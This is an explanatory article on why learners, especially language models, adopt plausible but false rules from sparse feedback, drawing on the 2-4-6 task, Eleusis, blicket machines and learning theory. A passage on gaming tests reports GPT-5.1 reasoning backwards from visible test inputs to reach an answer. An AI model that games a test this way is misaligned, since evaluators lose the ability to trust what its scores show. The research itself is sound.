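# Confident wrong rules: why AI models adopt plausible but false patterns when feedback is sparse, and how this is tested

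## What a confident wrong rule is

A learner that meets an unfamiliar puzzle, game or piece of software often has to work out its rules from a few examples, a few yes-or-no answers or an occasional success. Several different rules will usually fit so little evidence. A confident wrong rule is a false rule that fits the evidence, or seems to, and that the learner treats as settled. Psychologists have studied this failure in people since 1960, and AI researchers now look for it in language models.

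The standard example is a number game. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down triples of their own, with a reason for each, and he told them after each one whether it fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt "highly confident" of it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but 22 of the students announced a wrong rule first. A typical wrong answer is "even numbers rising by two".

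Two of the players show how this happens. The table lists all four trials the losing player made before her first announcement and five of the winning player's nine, with the players' reasons shortened.

| Player | Triple | Her reason | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 8-10-12 | two added each time | yes |
| | 14-16-18 | even numbers in order | yes |
| | 20-22-24 | even numbers in order | yes |
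| | 1-3-5 | two added each time | yes |
| | *announces "add two each time"* | | wrong |
| Winning | 8-10-12 | even numbers rising in twos | yes |
| | 2-6-10 | even numbers rising in fours | yes |
| | 6-4-2 | even numbers falling in twos | no |
| | 2-6-8 | even numbers ascending | yes |
| | 1-17-23 | ascending numbers | yes |
| | *announces "ascending numbers"* | | right |

The losing player got four yeses, but none of them showed whether the numbers had to rise by two. All four triples rose by two, so "add two" and "any increasing triple" both predicted a yes each time. Her last trial, 1-3-5, did rule out "even". The winning player tried 2-6-10 early, and the yes ruled out "add two". The losing player tried the same triple just after her failed announcement, explained the yes by saying that the middle number is the average of the other two, and announced that as the rule. She made four wrong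 announcements before the right one.

The *rule* is the pattern that decides the answers. The *learner* is the student or AI model trying to guess the rule, and the *hypothesis* is the learner's current guess.

Most of the learners discussed below are language models. A *language model* is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce more text, including answers, plans and computer code. Its *reasoning trace* is the text it writes while working, before or alongside its answer or action. A language model becomes an *agent* when it acts over many turns through surrounding software, called the *harness*. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes the harness as controlling what the model observes, which tools it has and what it remembers. An agent's score is therefore always a score for the model and harness together, as Anthropic's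 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

### Three forms of sparse feedback

Feedback is *sparse* when it carries little information about the rule. This can happen in at least three ways, which put the learner in rather different positions.

One way to make feedback sparse is to give the learner only a few worked examples. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019, shows a handful of pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the transformation. The solver can check a hypothesis against those pairs but cannot ask for another.

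In the 2-4-6 game, the learner chooses its own trials, but each trial returns only a yes or no, which is one bit of information. Four answers can come out in only sixteen ways, so four trials, however well chosen, can distinguish at most sixteen hypotheses. The card game Eleusis gives the same kind of feedback. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science*, a study published by the AI company Hugging Face, Louapre (2026) had language models play cards one at a time against a secret rule such as "only red cards". After each card, the models were told only whether it was accepted.

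The third form is a signal that comes only when the learner completes a whole level. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of small video games with no instructions or stated objective. A level ends when the player reaches a winning condition, which it has to discover. The player sees the board after every action and can learn a good deal about what the buttons do, but it gets feedback about the goal only once per level, and that feedback doesn't single out which of the preceding actions mattered.

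### When an error counts as confident

A *confident error* is a wrong hypothesis that the learner says is very likely true or acts on without further testing.

If the secret rule in Eleusis is "same colour as the previous card" and the first accepted card is red, only red cards can be accepted for the rest of the game. A player who concludes "red cards only" has misdescribed the rule but will be right about every remaining card. Louapre counts this as a correct answer. His program turns the player's hypothesis into code, simulates 100 random continuations from the current position, and accepts the hypothesis if it agrees with the rule on every card. The same hypothesis would fail immediately in a new game that opens with a black card. Whether a hypothesis is wrong therefore depends on the range of cases considered, and a tester should specify that range before counting errors.

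A learner can state a guess without being confident in it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models play a version of the 2-4-6 game in which the model must state a guess before each new triple. In that version, "add two each time" is only a working hypothesis, and a sensible first one. Announcing the same rule in Wason's experiment is a confident error, because his instructions told participants to announce a rule only when they were confident it was right.

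Wu, Zhang and Zhang report a clear case in *BBQ-Bench*, a test in which language models try to identify hidden functions by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. One function moved the alphabetically lowest letter of a string forward by one place in the alphabet, the second lowest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, kept submitting strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order. In such strings the second-lowest letter is also the second from the left, and the model concluded that a letter's position in the string determined its shift. For example, *abc* becomes *bdf* under either rule, but *cba* becomes *fdb* under the true rule and *ddd* under the model's. The model kept its hypothesis for all 20 rounds. Near the end it submitted an unsorted string but missed that the output contradicted its hypothesis. Much stronger models took the same test, and the best,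 Gemini 3 Pro, solved 92.5% of the tasks.

A confident error may do no immediate harm. Aioanei and colleagues describe a model that plays LS20, one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and mistakes a white plus on the floor for an object it has picked up. The plus had actually rotated a key to match the goal. The goal should now open under either explanation, and it does when the model walks there. The model still made a confident error under the definition, because it acted on the false explanation without testing it. It corrected itself some turns later.

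### What "confidence" refers to

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. They can ask the model to rate its confidence as a number. They can ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary or, where they have access, read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Or they can observe whether the model commits to an answer, accepts a bet, or keeps playing as if the question were settled. These measures often agree, but not always.

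Eleusis shows a gap between the number and the stake. At each turn the models rated their current hypothesis from 0 to 10, where 7 meant a 70% chance of being right, and separately decided whether to risk a formal guess. A correct guess now saves the point that waiting another turn would cost, and a wrong one costs two points. If *p* is the probability of being right, guessing pays when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 2, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

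A player that believes its own rating of 9 should therefore guess every time. At its low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash Preview guessed on only about a third of the turns when it gave that rating, so it did not act as confident as it claimed to be. Its behavior was a better guide than its ratings, because every model in the study rated its hypotheses too highly.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, illustrate the same kind of mismatch with a model that gives an event a 60% chance and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1, which is worth taking at any probability above one in three. They found such inconsistencies much rarer in the most capable models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the patient. The decisions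 contained some information about the patient's true condition that the stated probabilities did not, though the difference was small for the strongest models. For the best current models, it may therefore be reasonable to treat a stated probability and a willingness to bet as rough substitutes, at least in simple decisions like these.

A model can give the same false answer every time, so consistent answers are not necessarily correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and compared each answer with three further attempts. One model made nine errors, and for four of them all three further attempts gave the same wrong answer. Conversely, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports models that state high confidence even though their probabilities are spread over several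 answers and their accuracy is low.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared all three measures in the same models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it to a user or say "I don't know". The stated rating predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The answer probabilities did not consistently predict the choice better than correctness. If this also holds for hidden rules, which Kumaran did not test, then a high rating followed by a bold action is weaker evidence than it looks, because both partly reflect the same readiness to commit.

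All the measures of confidence can fail together. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that depended on the meaning of a word, without supplying the definition. Using the spread of ten repeated answers to tell a randomly chosen wrong answer from a randomly chosen right one worked about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's stated confidence did no better.

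### Failures that look similar

A player with a wrong rule has drawn a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence in front of it, and could often discover the mistake with one more trial. A falsely recalled fact is a different kind of error, though a model usually states it fluently and confidently too. When a language model gives a false birth date for a historical figure, the conversation contains no evidence from which to infer the date, and no experiment within it would help. The model has to look the date up. The fault was there before anyone asked. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an extreme case of such a fault, in which a model that predicts each word from only the two before it regularly produces ungrammatical sentences, whatever the prompt.

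Random guessing is easier to distinguish from a confident wrong rule when there are enough cases to look at. A guesser's mistakes follow no pattern, while a player who believes the rule is "add two" will reject every increasing triple with different steps, such as 1-17-23 or 2-6-10. A single success is less informative. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts that random play will sometimes get through a game's opening level, and reports runs of up to a million random steps to check that later levels can't be passed the same way.

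Overfitting is more closely related to confident wrong rules. In the ordinary sense, a model overfits when it memorises particular features of its training examples instead of learning the general principle, often because the examples contain noise, meaning accidents or mistakes that the model learns too. The 2-4-6 game has no noise, since every answer is true, and "add two" fits the losing player's record perfectly. The two problems are harder to distinguish when a learner mistakes a coincidence for a rule. In one Eleusis game, the rule was that ranks come in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 found this but added that spades and diamonds must alternate, because the accepted cards so far happened to do so. One could fairly call this overfitting to a small sample, and it is also a wrong hypothesis. It would be a confident error if the model then relied on it firmly.

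Exploiting a flaw in the scoring differs from adopting a confident wrong rule because a model that games a test has correctly worked out what earns the points. It pursues that instead of what the tester wanted. Wu and colleagues observed something similar. GPT-5.1 had been pursuing an idea about repeated letters when it saw the test inputs, many of which contained "ab", and it immediately switched to the correct rule, that the function checks for "ab". They concluded that it had reasoned backwards from the test. The model reached a true hypothesis by an unintended route, unlike the losing player in Wason's game, who reached the false rule "add two each time" without gaming the test.

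### The player who is merely unlucky

A careful player of the 2-4-6 game might test falling triples, odd numbers, large gaps and uneven gaps. All the results point to "any increasing triple", so she announces that rule with 95% confidence. The experimenter's rule is actually "increasing, with the last number less than a hundred times the first". Her reasoning is hard to fault, so has she made a confident error?

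Under the definition, a careful player who is confident in a false rule still has a confident wrong rule. This seems right, since anyone who relied on her answer would be misled just as badly as by a careless player's. But a single miss is no evidence of poor judgement, because a learner whose 95% claims come true 95% of the time is still wrong on one in twenty of them. Telling bad luck from overconfidence requires a record of many such claims.

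The Eleusis player with the red opening card, by contrast, can't be blamed for not testing "red cards only" against "same colour as the previous card". Both rules predict that every black card will be rejected, so no trial in that game can distinguish them. If they seemed equally plausible at the start, the player still has no reason to be more than 50% confident in either. A player who gives "red cards only" 50%, then finds that it fails when the next game opens with a black card, was wrong but not confident. A player who gave it 95% was already overconfident in the first game, even though no card in that game could have shown it.

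## Why many rules fit the same few results

Several hypotheses can agree with all the evidence but disagree about untested cases. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. The 2-4-6 game shows it well because one can list candidate rules and cross off those that an answer contradicts.

The table does this for eight rules that fit the opening triple. It uses the losing player's four trials and the same five trials from the winning player as before.

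| Candidate rule | Losing player | Winning player |
|---|---|---|
| even numbers rising by two | out at 1-3-5 | out at 2-6-10 |
| add two each time | still in | out at 2-6-10 |
| even numbers in increasing order | out at 1-3-5 | out at 1-17-23 |
| three even numbers in any order | out at 1-3-5 | out at 6-4-2 |
| the middle number is the average of the others | still in | out at 6-4-2 |
| the third number is the sum of the first two | out at 8-10-12 | out at 8-10-12 |
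| any three numbers | still in | out at 6-4-2 |
| any increasing triple | still in | still in |

Computer scientists call the rules that still fit the results the *version space*. *Learning Theory Part 1*, the UW-Madison lecture slides, defines it as the hypotheses in a set *H* that agree with every example.

The losing player's trials ruled out four of the eight rules. Her second and third trials ruled out none, because every remaining rule predicted a yes for both. When she announced "add two", three other rules on the list fitted her record equally well. She next announced one of those three, the rule about the average.

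The winning player's five trials left only one rule on this list, but rules outside the list fit them too. "Increasing, with the last number less than a hundred times the first" fits all five, and so does the same rule with any larger number in place of the hundred. A version space can shrink to one rule only because the learner started from a limited set.

### How many random examples are enough

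Suppose that the learner receives random examples instead of choosing its own trials, and picks any rule in *H* that fits them all. For a finite *H*, a standard result gives a number of examples that is enough to make a good pick likely:

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

Here *m* is the number of examples, |*H*| is the number of hypotheses, ε is the highest acceptable error rate on future cases, and δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a rule whose error rate is above ε.

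Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove the result in *COS 511*, the notes from a Princeton course, as follows. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits *m* independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). *H* contains at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all *m* examples is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

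For a million hypotheses, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sum is

*m* ≥ 10 × (13.816 + 2.996) = 168.1, so 169 examples.

After 169 random examples, any rule that fits them all has at least a 95% chance of being right in at least nine cases out of ten. A thousand times as many hypotheses would raise the number of examples needed only to 238, while halving ε would roughly double it, to 337.

Four examples are far too few to meet this bound. Even checking a single rule, fixed in advance, to the same standard would take 30. Learning from a few examples can still work, because the bound covers the worst case, where bad rules err only slightly more than one time in ten, and the Wisconsin slides note that such bounds are generally not tight. If every wrong rule in the million erred on 99% of cases, the chance that any of them fit all four examples would be at most 1,000,000 × 0.01⁴, or 1%. Puzzles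 with coloured grids may be closer to this easy case, since a wrong transformation will usually get at least one square wrong, while a wrong rule matches a yes-or-no answer by luck much more often.

The bound also requires independent examples, drawn from the same source as the cases on which the learner will later use the rule. And the learner must always have a rule that fits the examples, which is certain only if the true rule is in *H*, an assumption UW-Madison's slides call not very realistic. Without that assumption, the learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on the examples, and the number of examples required becomes (1/2ε²)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)), or 841 for the same million hypotheses. The guarantee also weakens, to the rule's error rate on new cases probably exceeding its error rate on the examples by no more than ε.

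The formula needs |*H*| because the learner picks its rule to fit the examples, so, as Schapire and Mittal explain, those examples are not independent tests of the rule. A bad rule would pass *m* independent random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*. Applying this bound to the learner's rule is a mistake, and it gives a requirement of 30 examples instead of 169. A player who invents a rule to fit four results and then counts them as four successful predictions is making the same mistake, and will be much too confident.

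### What a yes, a no and a finished level are worth

A learner that chooses its own questions can do much better than one given random examples. A well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the version space whatever the answer, which provides one bit of information. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives the general limit of at least log₂*N* questions to single out one of *N* hypotheses. For a million hypotheses, log₂*N* is 19.9, so the learner needs at least 20 questions. If each question halves the version space, 20 are enough to identify the rule exactly, whereas 169 random examples only make an approximately right rule likely.

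Nowak points out, however, that perfect questions may not exist. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) describes the opposite extreme, where each hypothesis accepts exactly one string of binary digits, like a combination lock. Each failed attempt rules out only one hypothesis, so finding the right one among *N* can take *N* − 1 attempts. For a million hypotheses, that is 999,999 attempts, compared with 20 perfect questions.

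A "level completed" signal in a game often provides little information per attempt. An outcome to which the learner gave probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. If the learner gives each attempt at a level a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, a failure carries about 0.014 bits and a success carries 6.6 bits. Because successes are so rare, the average is only 0.08 bits per attempt. At that rate, the learner would need about 250 attempts to collect the 20 bits needed to single out one of a million rules.

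Even a success can fit many explanations. If the player completed the level after 30 actions, any subset of those actions might have been the ones that mattered. There are 2³⁰ subsets, or about a billion, and all of them are consistent with the success. These figures are based only on the completion signal and exclude what the player learns from watching the board.

### Counting hypotheses about a machine

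Psychologists use a task small enough to count every hypothesis. A machine lights up when certain objects, called *blickets*, are on it, and the learner has to work out which objects are blickets and whether any one is enough or all must be present. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave a four-object version to people and language models. Each object either is or isn't a blicket, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible sets, and each set can go with the "any" rule or the "all" rule. That gives 32 hypotheses, or 2^(*N*+1) for *N* objects. Since 32 is 2⁵, no plan of yes-or-no tests can guarantee finding the right one in fewer than five.

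The next table shows how many hypotheses survive some simple results. It assumes that a machine with no blickets never lights up.

| Result | "Any" rules left | "All" rules left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing tested yet | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| A alone lights the machine | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| A and B together light it | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| A, B, C and D each fail alone | 1 | 12 | 13 |

If A lights the machine on its own, A is a blicket under all nine remaining hypotheses. If A and B light it together, the learner can't be sure about either object, because A alone might be responsible, or B alone, or both might be needed. Samiei and colleagues measure the information in a test as log₂ of the ratio of the number of hypotheses before it to the number after. By that measure, the success with A gives 1.8 bits and the success with the pair gives 1.1.

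The difference grows over several tests. Suppose A and B are the blickets and either one is enough to activate the machine. Testing the four objects one at a time gives yes, yes, no, no, and leaves a single hypothesis. If the machine needs both, the same four tests all give no and leave 13 hypotheses. The learner can then test pairs, but each pair that fails removes only one more hypothesis, as with Angluin's lock. Both the people and the models in the experiment ran more tests when the blickets had to act together.

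All these counts assume that the machine follows one of the two rules throughout. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) told a model about the "any" and "all" rules and then, in some games, changed the machine's rule partway through. A learner that keeps to its 32 hypotheses may then find that none of them fits, which at least warns it that something is wrong. It is worse off without that warning, when a false hypothesis happens to fit everything it has tried.

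### When a narrow rule deserves more belief

Crossing off hypotheses treats all the survivors alike, though some may be much more probable than others. *Bayes' rule* gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after examples *X*:

P(*h* | *X*) = P(*X* | *h*) × P(*h*) / Σ P(*X* | *h*′) × P(*h*′)

P(*h*) is the *prior*, the probability the learner assigns to *h* before seeing the examples. P(*X* | *h*) is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting those examples if *h* is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses in *H*, so the resulting probabilities, called the *posterior*, add up to one.

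Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, applied this to a number game. A hidden program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The learner sees one or more random examples of these and has to judge which other numbers the program would accept. If a hypothesis covers |*h*| numbers, each has a 1/|*h*| chance of being the next example, so *n* examples that fit have a likelihood of 1/|*h*|ⁿ. Among hypotheses that fit all the examples, those that cover fewer numbers therefore have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*.

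Here is how it works out for four hypotheses with equal priors, leaving 1 out of the powers of two:

| Hypothesis | Numbers covered | Posterior after 16 | Posterior after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| powers of two | 6 | 51% | 99.98% |
| square numbers | 10 | 31% | 0 |
| multiples of four | 25 | 12% | 0 |
| even numbers | 50 | 6% | 0.02% |

"Even numbers" still fits all four examples, but four random even numbers would very rarely all be powers of two. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) takes its title from this kind of reasoning. So a few examples can justify high confidence if they are chosen at random and the list of hypotheses is good.

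The size principle alone can't explain why people choose "powers of two", because it always favours the narrowest hypothesis that fits, which is "these four numbers and no others". That hypothesis has about five times the likelihood of "powers of two", yet Tenenbaum's eight participants generalised to the other powers of two almost without hesitation. A Bayesian learner has to give the four-number hypothesis a low prior to reach the same answer.

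The principle also depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picks a number without regard to the program and then checks whether the program accepts it, a hypothesis has a likelihood of 1 if it predicted the answer and 0 if it didn't, no matter how narrow it is. The same is true when the learner chooses the trials.

Suppose the numbers in the 2-4-6 game run from 1 to 30. Of the 4,060 possible increasing triples, 26 rise by two. If the losing player's four triples had been random examples of the rule, the size principle would have favoured "add two" over "any increasing triple" by (4,060/26)⁴, or about 600 million to one. But she chose the triples herself, and both rules predicted a yes for all four, so the correct factor is one, which favours neither rule. A learner that treats its own trials as random examples can therefore become almost certain of a false rule on evidence that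 doesn't favour it.

People seem only partly sensitive to whether examples were sampled randomly. Fernbach (2006) found in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* that people followed the size principle more often when the task made random sampling explicit, but still not consistently.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to state a principle by which a learner could exclude rules such as "these four numbers and no others". In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes, a thing is *grue* if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first rule implies that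 an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

One objection is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered by adding a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone whose language had "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so in that language the definition of "green" mentions a time. The two languages are exactly symmetrical, so we can't tell from grammar and logic alone which words to use for predictions.

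Goodman thought that people choose "green" over "grue" because they have used "green" in many more past predictions, making it better *entrenched*. This describes how people choose but doesn't prove that their predictions will be correct. Rules like "grue" do sometimes occur. For example, the machine that Alderete and colleagues built follows one rule up to a certain point and a different one after it.

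A learner with no preference among the rules that fit its results learns nothing about new cases. With eight possible cases, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into yes and no. Knowing the answers for three cases leaves 32 of these. For each of the five untried cases, 16 of the 32 predict yes and 16 predict no, the same even split as before the learner had any answers. Schapire and Mittal reach the same conclusion from the sample bound. If *H* contains every possible function, the number of examples required is always larger than the number the learner has, so learning is impossible.

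### Is confident error unavoidable?

It is tempting to conclude that a learner with sparse feedback is bound to make confident errors. The argument goes like this:

1. Sparse feedback leaves several rules that fit.
2. These rules disagree about some untried case, so at most one of them is true.
3. The learner has to settle on one of them in order to act.
4. The evidence doesn't single out the true one, so the learner will sometimes settle on a false one.
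5. A learner that has settled on a rule is confident in it.
6. Therefore the learner will sometimes be confident in a false rule.

Wrong guesses are unavoidable, because if *k* equally plausible rules remain, any way of choosing among them is right with probability 1/*k*. The losing player had four rules left on the short list. If they were equally plausible, her announcement had a one in four chance of being right, however well she reasoned at that point.

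The argument fails at the fifth step, because a learner can choose a rule without believing it. The losing player could have given "add two" a 25% chance of being right, kept it as a working guess and tried another triple.

The third step is doubtful too, since a learner can often act without settling on one rule. Tenenbaum's model calculates the probability that a new number fits the rule by adding up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include that number. After the single example 16, the four hypotheses in the table give 32 a probability of 69%, because all except "square numbers" include it. A learner that kept only the narrowest hypothesis would be certain that 32 fits, even though that hypothesis has only about an even chance of being true. Tenenbaum compared both methods with people's ratings in the full game. Averaging over hypotheses accounted for 91% of the variation in the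 ratings, and keeping only the narrowest accounted for 47%.

Some tasks do force a choice. Someone solving a grid puzzle has to submit a particular grid and can't run any further tests. Submitting that grid doesn't show that the solver is confident in it. To measure confidence, one has to look at the probability the solver assigns to the grid.

A better argument for the original conclusion is that the learner may not have thought of the true rule. The winning player had one rule left out of eight, and Bayes' theorem would give it a probability of 100%, whatever positive prior it started with. If the true rule has the hundredfold limit, she is certain and wrong even though her calculation is correct. She could avoid this certainty by reserving some probability for "none of these". How much to reserve is a matter of judgement, since nobody can calculate the likelihood of a hypothesis that nobody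 has stated.

Even a very good reasoner will therefore make some confident errors. The number depends on how often it claims to be confident, which sparse feedback doesn't force it to do. A well-calibrated learner with four equally plausible rules left wouldn't claim to be confident in any of them.

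## Which fitting rule a learner prefers

When several rules fit the same results, the learner's choice between them depends on something other than the results, called its *inductive bias*. In the 2-4-6 game, the losing player's four yeses favoured neither "add two" nor "any increasing triple". If she thought "add two" was ten times as probable as the other rule before those answers, she should still think so after them.

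A learner may prefer one fitting rule over another for at least three reasons. It may favour rules that are simple by some measure, rely on features that happened to predict the answer in its training data, or favour the kinds of rule it has seen most often. All three can lead to the same wrong rule, so an error alone rarely shows which was responsible.

### A preference for simple functions

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, determine which function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If random parameters produced every function equally often, 100 million random draws would almost certainly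 never produce the same one twice. Instead, simple functions came up again and again. The probability of a function *f* was at most about

P(*f*) ≈ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants and K(*f*) measures how far one can compress the list of the function's 128 outputs. "Always no" compresses to almost nothing, while a list of 128 coin tosses barely compresses at all.

The preference has to be this strong because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. If the probability were instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 32 times as probable as functions of complexity 50.

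Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training answers, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test. The networks with the strong preference did much better than those with the weak one when the true function was simple, but all of them did badly when it was very complex. The *no free lunch* theorems imply that all these learners perform equally badly when averaged over every possible true function, so a preference for simplicity helps only because the functions people care about are usually simple.

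Some of the preference for simplicity follows from probability theory alone. As *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains, Bayesian comparison favours simpler hypotheses even when the learner doesn't give them a higher prior. This is because a hypothesis that could have fitted many results assigns less probability to each. The size principle in Tenenbaum's number game holds for much the same reason.

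### Shortcuts in the training data

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails in other circumstances, and isn't what the designers wanted the network to learn. A network that prefers simple features learns a shortcut when the simplest feature that works in training isn't the intended one.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows how extreme the effect can be. In one of its artificial datasets, any one of several features was enough to separate the two classes. A single straight cut worked for the simplest feature, while the classes lay in five alternating bands along each of the others. After training, the networks did no better than chance when the simple feature was scrambled, but they still scored perfectly when all the other features were scrambled at once. Adding more of the complex features made no difference.

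The harm here comes as much from the training data as from the network, since relying on the simple feature would do no harm if it were reliable everywhere. People would not always notice a shortcut, either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes earlier work on image networks that depended so heavily on surface statistics that filtering the training images badly damaged their test performance. The paper itself finds that a preference for simplicity can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's.

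The resulting problem for testers is *underspecification*, meaning that training can produce several models that are equally accurate on the usual test but behave differently on new kinds of data. In the example with the bands, a network using only the simple feature and a network using only a complex one would both score perfectly on fresh examples from the same source, but they would perform very differently if someone scrambled the simple feature. A tester therefore has to separate the features to find out which rule a network has learned.

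Chance also affects which function a network learns. Mingard and colleagues trained the same kind of network from 1,000 random starting points, and it fitted the 64 training answers every time but learned many different functions. Recent language models also solve some puzzles in ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid tasks, using rules the designers did not intend.

Most of this evidence is several years old and comes from small networks. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier demonstrations had relied on partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a "feature". They gave a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. These networks also learn by changing their parameters, whereas a language model facing a hidden rule normally keeps its parameters fixed and works out its hypotheses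 in text. A preference that shapes training may therefore not carry over to the hypotheses the trained model writes. Researchers have to test language models directly to find out, and since 2025 several groups have done so with the blicket machine.

### One cause or two

An experimenter can use the blicket machine to reveal a learner's prior by presenting evidence that fits two rules equally well. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, did this with children aged four and five and with psychology undergraduates. Participants first watched a machine that lit up either for certain single objects or only for a particular pair. They then saw three new objects, D, E and F. Neither D nor E lit the machine alone, but D and F together did. Nobody tried F alone, so either F is enough by itself or the machine needs both D and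 F. A participant who calls D a blicket has chosen the second explanation.

The table gives the share of judgements that called D a blicket.

| | After seeing single objects work | After seeing only a pair work |
|---|---|---|
| 32 children | 19% | 66% |
| 138 adults | 7% | 24% |

The children were more willing than the adults to call objects blickets in general, including E, but this can't fully explain the difference between the groups, because seeing the pair raised the rate at which children called D a blicket by 47 points and the adults' rate by only 17. Lucas and colleagues suggest that adults have learned to expect causes to work on their own, while children have weaker expectations and so pay more attention to the evidence they see.

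A strong prior does not fully justify the adults' answers, because every object had failed alone in the training with the pair. This rules out the "any" rule if the machine is reliable and works the same way throughout. Adults who returned to the "any" rule may have thought that the machine sometimes failed or worked differently with new objects, or they may not have applied what they had learned in the training.

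Early language models used such evidence too poorly to show a preference. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reported that Google's LaMDA was largely unable to keep track of it, and suggested that this kind of learning might need real-world exploration. Later models, also trained largely on text, did much better. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues gave a text version of the experiment to models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models, like the adults, favoured a single cause even after seeing that only a pair worked.

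GX-Chen and colleagues also let models run their own tests on machines with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. A model could add or remove one object at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then had to identify the blickets. Models generally did worse when the machine needed both blickets than when either was enough, and worse with eight objects than with four. A program that always took the most informative next step solved every game.

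The "all" games appear to be harder in themselves, although GX-Chen and colleagues take the program's success as a sign that they are not. In their own results for games with eight objects, random steps left about 30 of the 512 hypotheses possible in an average "any" game and about 64 in an average "all" game. GPT-4o left one or two in the "any" games and about 40 in the "all" games. So some of the gap comes from the task, though for GPT-4o probably not all of it.

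They also see a sign of bias in models exploring "any" machines less than "all" machines. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the 85 children tried about as many combinations on both. The models' uneven exploration is weaker evidence of bias, because an "any" machine usually takes fewer tests to work out, and a learner that stops once it knows the answer should explore it less.

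A better comparison removes exploration. GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models a record of the program's tests, which left only one possible hypothesis. All the models improved on the "all" rule, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on "all" than on "any". Inductive bias in the strict sense can't explain these errors, because the models had no second fitting hypothesis to prefer.

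Two of the published transcripts show different kinds of mistake. In one, objects 2 and 5 had to be on the machine together to light it. GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that object 2 had lit the machine alone, an error that happened to suit a single cause, and concluded that 5 wasn't a blicket. In the other, the machine needed both 5 and 7. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the light came on when 7 joined the other objects and went off when 7 left, and concluded that 7 was enough. The observations it listed fit both that rule and the true one.

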